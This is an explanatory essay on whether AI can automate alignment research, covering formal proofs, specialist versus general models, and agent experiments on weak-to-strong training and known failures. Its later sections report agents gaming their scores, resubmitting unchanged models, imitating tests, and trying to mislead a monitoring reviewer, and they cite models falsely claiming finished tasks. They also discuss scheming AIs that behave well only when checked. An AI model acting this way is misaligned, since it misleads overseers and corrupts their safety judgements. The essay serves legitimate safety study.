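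Li and colleagues' main result takes about a page to prove, and they don't credit an AI with it. Given the definitions, a good AI prover might well have found the proof. The harder part was probably realising that a dishonest debater can best avoid detection by using a fragile argument, and that a quantity from another branch of computer science is the right measure of fragility. That part is closer to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research.

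### Estimates and guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, wants to estimate how often an AI would do something catastrophic by examining the structure of its neural network. Random testing can miss rare behavior. If an AI does something catastrophic on one input in a trillion, a million random tests would have only a one in a million chance of finding it. Proving that an AI never does something catastrophic may be impossible, and the claim may be false.

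ARC's approach starts by treating events as independent until there's a reason not to. If a catastrophe requires two parts of a network to be active together, and each is active on one input in a thousand, the first estimate is one in a million. A researcher who then finds that both parts respond to the same word would raise the estimate. This takes much less work than a proof, which would have to account for every possible connection between the two parts. But the estimate accounts only for the connections somebody has found, so new information can overturn it. Lean can't check whether an estimate is reasonable unless somebody first defines "reasonable", and finding that definition is a large part of ARC's problem.

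In 2024, a group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a more ambitious plan called "guaranteed safe AI". It would give an AI system three things: a mathematical model of how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it does. AI provers could do much of the verifier's work, which would make the plan more practical but would not improve the world model or the specification.

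So far, AI provers have had their successes outside alignment. Tsoukalas and colleagues say their system's successes are concentrated in fields like combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Lean's library is mature and problems often break into manageable parts. Their closest result to alignment concerns an algorithm for problems in which one side tries to lower a number that the other tries to raise, much as two debating AIs compete over a judge's verdict. The system found a better setting for the algorithm and proved that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* steps. But the proof covers only problems that are convex for the side lowering the number and concave for the side raising it, and neural networks aren't nearly so simple. OpenAI's manuscripts include results in theoretical computer science, the field that theorems about debate belong to, so the lack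 of results on alignment may partly reflect which problems people have given these systems.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement is the one its writer meant. Even mathematicians often write down something other than what they meant. In two of the Erdős problems, the word "density" had more than one possible meaning. DeepMind's system found proofs for one meaning, then people amended the problems to use another, and the system had to solve them again. In another case, it proved a result about real-valued functions, but Ben Green, the mathematician who had posed the problem, explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The answer to his intended question depended on a counterexample that numerical experiments had suggested.

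Mathematicians can usually repair such mistakes because they know what they meant, or can ask. They can also test a definition against known cases. When Gemini translated 492 conjectures about number sequences into Lean, the prover first had to show that each formal definition gave the right opening terms. Alignment researchers could similarly check that a definition of "safe" rules out every dangerous behaviour they know about. This check would be weaker, because a wrong definition of a sequence usually gives a wrong term early on, while a wrong definition of safety can rule out every known danger and still permit one nobody has thought of.

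The proof shows that the tiny network's output never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. It doesn't show that 1 is a safe value, that real inputs will stay between 0 and 1, or that the distance between two numbers was the right thing to compute. If the inputs were readings from two altimeters, both could be wrong by the same amount, and the network would indicate perfect agreement even if the aircraft were about to hit a hill. Engineers could define a correct warning for the aircraft networks that Katz studied, but nobody has a formula that defines, in terms of a language model's parameters and text, when the model is deceiving someone.

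A score can also omit requirements that a valid solution must meet. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem for AlphaEvolve, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Finding out what a score omits probably takes much longer than writing it down. These experts could recognise an invalid solution when they saw one, but people can't always do that when the solution is a method for controlling an AI more capable than its users.

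Tsoukalas and colleagues found that when their system failed, it often produced a long proof that looked nearly finished, with a single "sorry" (a placeholder for a missing proof) in a supporting result. That supporting result was the original problem in slightly different words. Telling the system not to do this didn't stop it. A plan to prove an AI safe can fail in the same way if it leaves the definition of "safe" to be filled in later, because writing that definition may require most of the knowledge of people, machines and deception that a narrow prover was supposed to do without.

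## Why useful research assistants have been general-purpose models

The DeepMind team's work on the Erdős problems needed Gemini but not AlphaProof. Other developers have also compared specialised models with general ones since 2022, and the general models have mostly done better. These comparisons were seldom fair, because the better model was usually also newer or larger. "Specialised" here means only that the developers focused a model's training on one field. Such a model can still be good at many other things, in which case it isn't narrow.

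### Two early specialists

General models beat the first two attempts, and even those general models are now several generations old. In November 2022, Meta AI presented Galactica, a language model for science (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). The team trained it on 106 billion tokens of text, 83% from scientific papers and only 1% from ordinary web pages. They suspected that general models waste computing power on text that teaches them little about science. About half the training text for PaLM, a general Google model, was social media conversation. Good scientific text is scarcer, so they trained Galactica on the same text several times.

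This worked well at first. The largest Galactica model, with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), solved 20.4% of the problems in a mathematics test called MATH, while PaLM, with 540 billion, solved 8.8%. Even a Galactica model with 30 billion parameters did better than PaLM. The choice of text doesn't fully explain these results, because the team also taught Galactica to write out its working step by step, but they are still the best early evidence that a specialist can beat a much larger general model.

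Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, is poor evidence that specialist models stay narrow. It also beat two general models, BLOOM and OPT-175B, on BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tasks. To follow its training material, a model has to learn a great deal about language and the world.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a language model on a mixture of financial and general text. Its 2023 paper, *BloombergGPT*, mainly compared the model with three general models that outsiders could run, and it did well against them. A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published scores with those of two stronger general models and of small models that other researchers had trained for a single task.

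| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Judging the mood of financial news and posts | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

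GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks, and the researchers thought its larger size might be the reason. Differences in training compute also make the earlier comparisons harder to interpret. The compute needed to train a language model grows roughly with its parameters multiplied by its training tokens. By the figures in *BloombergGPT* (2023), BloombergGPT took about three times as much compute to train as GPT-NeoX, one of the general models it was compared with, and a little over half as much as GPT-3. Financial text probably did help, however, because BloombergGPT also beat BLOOM on all four tasks with less than a third of BLOOM's parameters.

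The narrowest systems in the table scored highest on two of the tasks. The one that found names was a simple statistical program trained on documents much like those in the test. It scored 82.7, while the same kind of program trained on general text scored 17.2. A narrow tool can therefore be excellent as long as the task stays the same and someone has labelled plenty of similar examples. Alignment researchers could use such tools to sort transcripts, but much of their work is setting up tasks that nobody has done before.

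### The informatics olympiad

OpenAI made a more direct comparison at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes three of its models. The first, o1, was a general model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, was a copy of o1 trained further on hard programming problems. The third, o3, was a later general model.

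OpenAI's engineers also designed a strategy for o1-ioi in the contest. They split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model then invented test inputs, and the engineers' software grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. The software scored the groups, partly by how well their programs did on the public examples, and submitted up to the 50 programs the rules allowed per problem.

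At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored about 156. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems under the same submission limit, and it scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of roughly 360, without anyone designing an elaborate strategy for it. In training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one.

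The specialist model, o1-ioi, was weak mostly at selecting which of its programs to submit. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362.14, so it had already written many of the programs it needed but failed to select them.

Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, show how much each change contributed:

- The general model o1 had a rating of 1673.
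- Extra training on programming raised it to 1807.
- The full selection strategy raised it to 2214.
- The later general model, o3, reached 2724.

Under the formula behind such ratings, a contestant with o3's 510-point lead over o1-ioi finishes ahead about 95% of the time. But o3 also had more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not report a version of o3 specialised in the same way. The only comparison that starts from the same model is between o1 and its specialised version, o1-ioi, which rated 541 points higher. The next general model, o3, improved on o1 by more, rating 1,051 points higher.

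Strategies designed by people are still useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose OpenAI model that anyone can download. All the specialisation was in their harness, which generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked them and submitted the best in rotation, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi.

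### The mathematical olympiads of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's change of approach in mathematics looks like even clearer evidence in favor of general models. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Google's general model explores several solutions in parallel, scored 35. It worked in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean, and it finished within the students' time limit.

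But this Gemini model was partly specialised. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that their team gave it extra reinforcement learning with theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and general advice on olympiad problems. The result shows that a general model with some specialised training can beat a dedicated prover, but not how much that training added.

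OpenAI's general-purpose model, which also scored 35, is better evidence for generality. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI claimed that it hadn't built the model specifically for the olympiad, but this rests on the company's word. *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025) notes that OpenAI didn't enter the competition officially, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former medallists graded the model's proofs.

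Specialised training was still worth doing in 2026. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built by training Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open language models, for olympiad mathematics. The official graders gave it 30 points, one more than it needed for gold, and it found its four complete proofs within 76 minutes.

General models did at least as well in a separate trial. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models on the same six problems in different harnesses. Claude Fable 5, a general Anthropic model, completed the contest. The score of another general model, GLM 5.2, rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 when the researchers replaced its developer's coding harness with their own. Other AI models audited these proofs and three former medallists reviewed the audits, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with Nemotron's. Still, changing only the harness added 11.3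 points, so a comparison between a specialist and a general model can depend heavily on which has the better harness.

### Why developers build one general model

Broad training gives a model many of the skills used in research, such as reading papers, writing code, planning experiments and explaining results. A specialist may be better at the central task and still do worse overall. Suppose a project has five steps and fails if any step fails. A general model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of its projects. A specialist that succeeds 99% of the time at two steps but only 70% at the other three finishes about 34%. These figures treat the steps as independent and assume that no person or other program takes over the specialist's weak steps. A laboratory that gave those steps to a general model would still be relying on one.

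Companies also favour general-purpose models because they can spread the cost of training over many uses. As a hypothetical example, if broad training costs $500 million and adapting the model to each use costs $20 million, a company can serve ten uses from one model for $700 million. Training and adapting ten separate models would cost $5.2 billion. The saving would be large whenever most of the expense is in the shared training, and the company can spend some of the saving on a bigger shared model. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has increasingly organised its research around a small number of directions that improve with more computing power, because it thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier. A specialised model also loses value quickly if the next general model overtakes it, as o3 overtook o1-ioi.

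Alignment also has very little text to train a specialist on. If researchers had written 20,000 alignment papers of 15,000 tokens each, the total would be 300 million tokens, less than 0.3% of the text Meta used for Galactica. Developers can make more data by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, but this requires a reliable way to recognise a success. AlphaProof used Lean, which checks formal proofs automatically. Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check. On two of the 2026 olympiad problems, both of Nemotron's AI graders gave credit to proofs that earned only one point out of seven from the official graders. Graders of alignment arguments would probably make such mistakes more often, and fewer people could correct them. Pachocki observes that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others, which favours mathematics and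 programming over deciding what a safety test has missed.

The shortage of data is a strong argument against training an alignment research model from scratch, but a weaker one against adapting a general model, which can already read and program and might need far fewer examples.

Customers' preferences also push developers towards a single product. Until early 2026, OpenAI offered a separate line of coding models called Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* explains that the new general model incorporated the coding ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, and that the name was meant partly to simplify the choice between models. The general model retained almost all of the specialist's ability, scoring slightly higher on one difficult programming test (57.7% against 56.8%) and slightly lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work (75.1% against 77.3%). A laboratory that wanted an alignment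 researcher for its own staff wouldn't have to consider customers' preference for a single product.

### Necessity or choice

Even if a specialist model could do the job, a company would prefer a general one because it is cheaper and more convenient. Pachocki gives direct evidence that such preferences matter. He wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI believed it could make its models better at mathematics research specifically if it focused on that. It had chosen not to prioritize this because automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, seemed more urgent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, takes Pachocki to mean that developers can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it towards those two aims.

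Pachocki was stating a belief about what extra effort would achieve, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that tests it. He also wasn't proposing a narrow mathematics model. The obvious way to follow his suggestion would be to train OpenAI's latest general model further on mathematics. That would produce a general model that is unusually good at mathematics.

Models specialized for coding tend to keep their broader abilities, as GPT-5.3-Codex did. It scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 62.2% for the older general model GPT-5.2. Yet on GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, both models matched or beat human professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. They also scored almost equally on a test of difficult science questions.

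Small models can have more uneven abilities. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and trained them on answers written by its much larger model R1, a method called distillation. The smallest, based on a mathematical version of Qwen, beat the general model GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did worse on graduate-level science questions. This is closer to what supporters of a narrow AI want, although competition problems are very different from research, and the small model's skill depended on the larger training efforts behind Qwen and R1.

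Nearly all the successful specialists since Galactica have depended on a general model in some way. OpenAI made o1-ioi from o1, Google made its 2025 olympiad entry from Gemini, and even AlphaProof learned from problems that Gemini had translated. We would expect this pattern if broad training were necessary for research, but also if it were merely convenient, because a developer that already has a good general model has little reason to train a new one from scratch on less text.

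### How much the pattern counts against narrow skill

Nobody has built a useful narrow alignment researcher, which is what we would expect if narrow skill weren't enough for the work. But developers might not have built one even if narrow skill were enough, because general models were cheaper to share and easier to sell. The more likely they were not to build one for those reasons, the weaker the evidence that narrow skill isn't enough.

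Suppose someone starts out undecided, giving each possibility a 50% chance. If developers would have had a 90% chance of not building a narrow researcher even though one was possible, the probability that narrow skill is insufficient rises only to

1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

The result is 67% if that chance was 50%, and 91% if it was 10%. The economic reasons and Pachocki's remark suggest the chance was high, so the absence of a narrow alignment researcher is fairly weak evidence that one is impossible.

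The failures of individual systems are more informative. AlphaProof failed on the Erdős problems without Gemini, and the program that found names in financial agreements did badly after training on the wrong kind of text. Contests should also favour specialists, since the problems are well defined and past problems can be used for practice. If general models can keep up with specialists even there, specialists will probably find it harder to compete at alignment research, where choosing the problem is part of the work. A specialist could still be useful for tasks that stay the same across projects, such as sorting transcripts or checking proofs, but these are far less than the 99% of tasks that Leike hoped to automate.

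## Experiments with AI agents that do alignment research

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 measured how much alignment research general models can do by themselves. "Automated alignment researcher" (AAR) is Anthropic's term for an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments. In both studies, people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents did most of the remaining work.

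### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers can imitate this by training a large model on examples labelled by a smaller one, including the examples it labelled wrongly. They then compare the large model with a copy trained on the correct labels.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Their main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The agents tried to raise a score called performance gap recovered (PGR):

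PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *s* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and *c* is its accuracy after learning from the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5.

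Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after working a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the accuracies in the example, a PGR of 0.23 would mean that the student was right 64.6% of the time, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

The comparison favours the agents, because the two researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. But many of their ideas were sensible. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples on which the teacher was most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. A stranger one, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the student only on examples whose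 labels fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts internally.

People still helped by giving each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from, which made the group improve faster and finish with a higher score. Agents that weren't given different directions soon converged on a few approaches. More detailed guidance seemed to hurt, however. In preliminary tests, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse because they couldn't run a quick check before starting a full experiment.

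### Cheating and the production trial

The agents also found ways to raise their score that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, agents took the examples they were least sure about, changed one prediction and resubmitted the whole set. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. On a programming task, the student was supposed to judge whether solutions were correct, but agents bypassed both the teacher and the student by running the code. Wen and colleagues blocked some of these tricks, but the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

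To test whether the ideas worked beyond the chat task, the researchers tried two of them on mathematics and programming. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on what the student could do before training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas, though not the best one, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, then corrects the labels using the student's own preferences. At production scale it gained only half a point, which was within the noise, because the model's preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers had asked the model to choose between A and B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would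 have worked better. So far, the large gain has appeared only in small models.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader set of problems: ten known failures for which tests already existed or were easy to make. These included deception, power-seeking, leaking private information, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). The agents worked on one failure at a time, using small open models that had plenty of room to improve.

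Their harness worked like this:

1. Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed published methods for fixing the failure.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the survey and all the results so far. Each chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before it had any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected any method that used test data, copied answers from a stronger model or differed from its description.
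4. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program tested the model and posted the score where all five agents could see it.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving.

Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the program calculated what share the method had closed of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. An improvement from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of these shares by multiplying all *n* of them together and taking the *n*th root.

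A geometric mean rewards methods that improve every test. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, while another closes 50% on all three. The ordinary averages are 63% and 50%, so the first method looks better. The geometric means are

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43 and (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.5

so the second method wins. If a method closes none of the gap on one test, the product is zero, and so is the final score, however well the method does on the other tests. A model that has really become more honest should do better on every honesty test, whereas one that has learned a trick for a single test won't.

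### Whether the fixes carried over

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden tests, the agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model.

They then used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents a scenario, talks to the model being tested and grades its worst behaviour. The agents' methods reduced bad behaviour for almost every failure and length of conversation, and also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour rather than just their scores. But the result depended on people choosing varied tests. When agents tried to improve the score on a single test, the gains didn't carry over.

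Anthropic's summary describes fixes that didn't degrade capabilities, but the models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The harness accepted these methods because it had only 200 questions on following instructions, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop was clearly more than chance, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen only about once in a thousand times. The runs aren't fully independent, since they share questions and some share a starting model, but the methods probably did make the models worse at following instructions.

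In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for such a small dataset, but the early version had already had some alignment training. The 65% also comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet was optimising for, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

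### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers to propose methods of their own. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

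The human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues see the result as support for dividing the work rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

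On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap while human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's ideas, and the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea. Both used the same basic approach of training the model to give the answer under pressure that it would have given without pressure. The agents did better mainly by trying and refining many versions. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique.

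In a comparison of 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same human-written research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary. In a test on sycophancy, removing the survey of that research lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each figure comes from a single run.

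Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in 1,601 attempts and excluded 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some attempts did more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The true rate may be higher, since an AI monitor found these cases partly by reading the agents' reasoning. The agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could do more damage.

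### Narrow assignments and general agents

These agents did useful alignment work, but each was a general-purpose Claude model with only its permissions restricted. The results therefore support giving AI narrow assignments, but they aren't evidence that a narrowly capable AI could do this work.

The agents also used much of their general ability to read papers, write code, explain their methods and work out why experiments had failed. Wen and colleagues considered a simpler search that selects and varies ideas using only their scores. If a training run fails because of a bad setting, such a search may abandon the whole approach, while an agent that can read the training logs can fix the setting and try again. The agent did better in their preliminary tests, which are the closest either study comes to comparing general models with something narrower.

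Some of the cheating also depended on general ability. An agent that disguises a forbidden plan has to predict what its reviewer will believe. Yudkowsky worried in 2021 that alignment research would require an AI to think about such things. These agents showed this skill when their only assignment was to improve test scores.

However, neither study showed a narrow model failing. People had already decided which failures mattered, how to measure them and what counted as cheating, so the agents had less to work out than they would on open-ended research questions. A specialist trained on machine learning papers and code might manage a good part of the remaining work. But it might not stay harmless, because someone could replace the safety tests with capability tests and use the same loop to search for ways to make a model more capable.

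Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main limit on alignment research, now that agents can propose and run experiments. If they're right, a narrow AI that only raised scores would speed up the part of the work that is already getting easier.

### How honest agents could produce a false assurance

Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because tests could show whether a fix worked. Much alignment research has no such check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that agents could make people confident that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent is scheming.

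They imagine a chain of AIs like Clymer's, in which each one helps people estimate the probability that the next is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, people release the next AI.

Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance to cause one, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results imply about the real danger and combine many such results into a single estimate. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which humans systematically misjudge.

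Training can hide errors on such tasks. Suppose an agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and human reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 errors and miss 26. Developers then train the agent on the reviewers' feedback until it makes only eight obvious errors, but all 20 subtle ones remain. The reviewers now catch about nine errors and miss about 19. The number of errors they catch has fallen by almost 90%, but the number they miss has fallen by only about a quarter.

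An agent may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could let the model under test detect the test. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

Even if every result is correct, people can go wrong when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. Suppose the starting probability of scheming is 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 to 1,024, which is a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do, there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless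 if it is. The probability of scheming is then about

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 10%

This is about a hundred times the first estimate, although no paper reported a false result. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not know what those assumptions are.

Scientists in other fields make similar mistakes and usually recover. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, people might discover the mistake only after releasing a misaligned AI.

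The argument shows how a false assurance could arise, but not how often it would. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also share assumptions and make errors that reviewers miss. They cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes present bad work as good. But people caught those cases, so the figures are weak evidence of how many errors would go unnoticed.

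Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies. Developers could train an agent on a similar task that is easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also becomes good at designing new ones. But to find out whether this worked, someone would have to judge the new tests, which is the original difficulty. Developers could also break a hard judgement into easier ones, as in AI debate. Some of the smaller questions may still require judgement, though, and debate rules generally rely on the answers fitting together like steps in a logical argument, whereas a safety estimate combines uncertain evidence whose errors may be linked, as in the ten papers.

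A narrow alignment researcher would learn from the same human feedback as a general one and could make the same kinds of error. Its narrowness might make it less able to seize power, but wouldn't make its safety assessments more accurate.

### Whether judging an idea is easier than producing one

Leike's case for an alignment MVP relied partly on the idea that people can recognise good research they couldn't have produced. This is clearly true of some problems. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 2,021 takes trial and error, but anyone can quickly check that 43 × 47 works.

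Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that alignment is like this. Their main argument against having an AI solve alignment is that the AI itself would be dangerous, and their secondary argument is that humans couldn't tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. Carlsmith quotes an example from Yudkowsky, who pointed out that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, even though both were honest humans. Yudkowsky expected it to be even harder to judge an alien mind that might be lying.

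This is good evidence that people struggle to judge broad claims about how hard alignment is, but weaker evidence that they struggle to judge individual experiments. Supporters of Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree that one of Chen and colleagues' methods made a small model lie less often on a test, and still disagree about whether it would help with a much more capable model.

Carlsmith also points out that people judge a piece of work partly by what they know about its source. A detective may believe a detailed alibi because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent it, but the same details would mean little if the suspect were superintelligent. Researchers also usually have reason to think that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. They may lack that reason with an AI, so they have to rely more on evidence from the work itself.

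A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised the more specific problem that people may not notice the ideas an AI leaves out, even if they can judge every idea it gives them. If they ask whether a paper has overlooked an important idea, they can usually check any idea the AI names, but they have nothing to check if it replies that nothing is missing.

The reader gave an example from neuroscience, where some researchers had found that nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical signals in about one millisecond, while others had found about ten. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both numbers. The reader suspected that one group was measuring something else, perhaps how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, and someone had to think of that explanation before anyone could test it.

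Carlsmith replied that this still counts as empirical research in his sense, because experiments could test the explanation once someone suggested it. He also thought that getting an AI to suggest it was no harder, in principle, than getting one to suggest a better design for a neural network. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve that problem, and alignment researchers could use the solution. The reader largely accepted the comparison but doubted that existing training methods would achieve either.

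### Automating the checkable work first

To address these difficulties, Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using it to improve how people judge conceptual work. Some empirical research consists of raising a measured score, as in the two Anthropic studies. Other empirical research resembles ordinary science, in which researchers have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations.

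He gives examples of how this could work. Researchers could train an AI without showing it certain recent results in string theory, a specialised branch of physics, then ask physicists from other fields to rediscover those results with the AI, using different methods to check its answers. If the physicists succeed with one method, that method has helped them judge work they couldn't have judged alone. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

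Another group of experiments would study how an AI's behaviour changes as tasks become harder. Researchers could train it on tasks of difficulty 1 and test whether it still behaves well at difficulty 2, where they can also check its behaviour. This would give them some evidence about how it would behave at difficulty 3, where they can't check. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of these experiments, and unlike biologists, they wouldn't have to wait for cells to grow.

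Wen and colleagues' agents were already working on a problem of this kind: how to get a strong model to learn reliably from a weaker supervisor. With a solution, people could train AI on research tasks that they can't score accurately. The failed production trial suggests that the agents haven't yet found a method that works outside the laboratory.

The weakest point in Carlsmith's plan is the last step, from work that people can check to work that they can't. An AI that behaves well at difficulties 1 and 2 may behave differently at difficulty 3, and a scheming AI could behave well as long as it thought people were checking. Carlsmith thinks current models probably aren't scheming and hopes that the first AIs able to do this research won't be either. He adds that these AIs only need to match top human experts, so people wouldn't have to judge the work of a superintelligence at this stage.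 Bowkis and colleagues would still object that even honest researchers can share a mistaken assumption about what the easier experiments show.

Another of Carlsmith's readers argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate. Developers can judge it by objective results such as revenue, and they can usually try again after a failure. Alignment researchers have to rely on human judgement and may not get a second chance. Carlsmith basically agreed, and said this was one reason to slow capabilities research. Chen and colleagues' experiments took about 30 minutes each, but they also worry that some failures may appear only when an agent has worked for days, which would make progress on those failures much slower.

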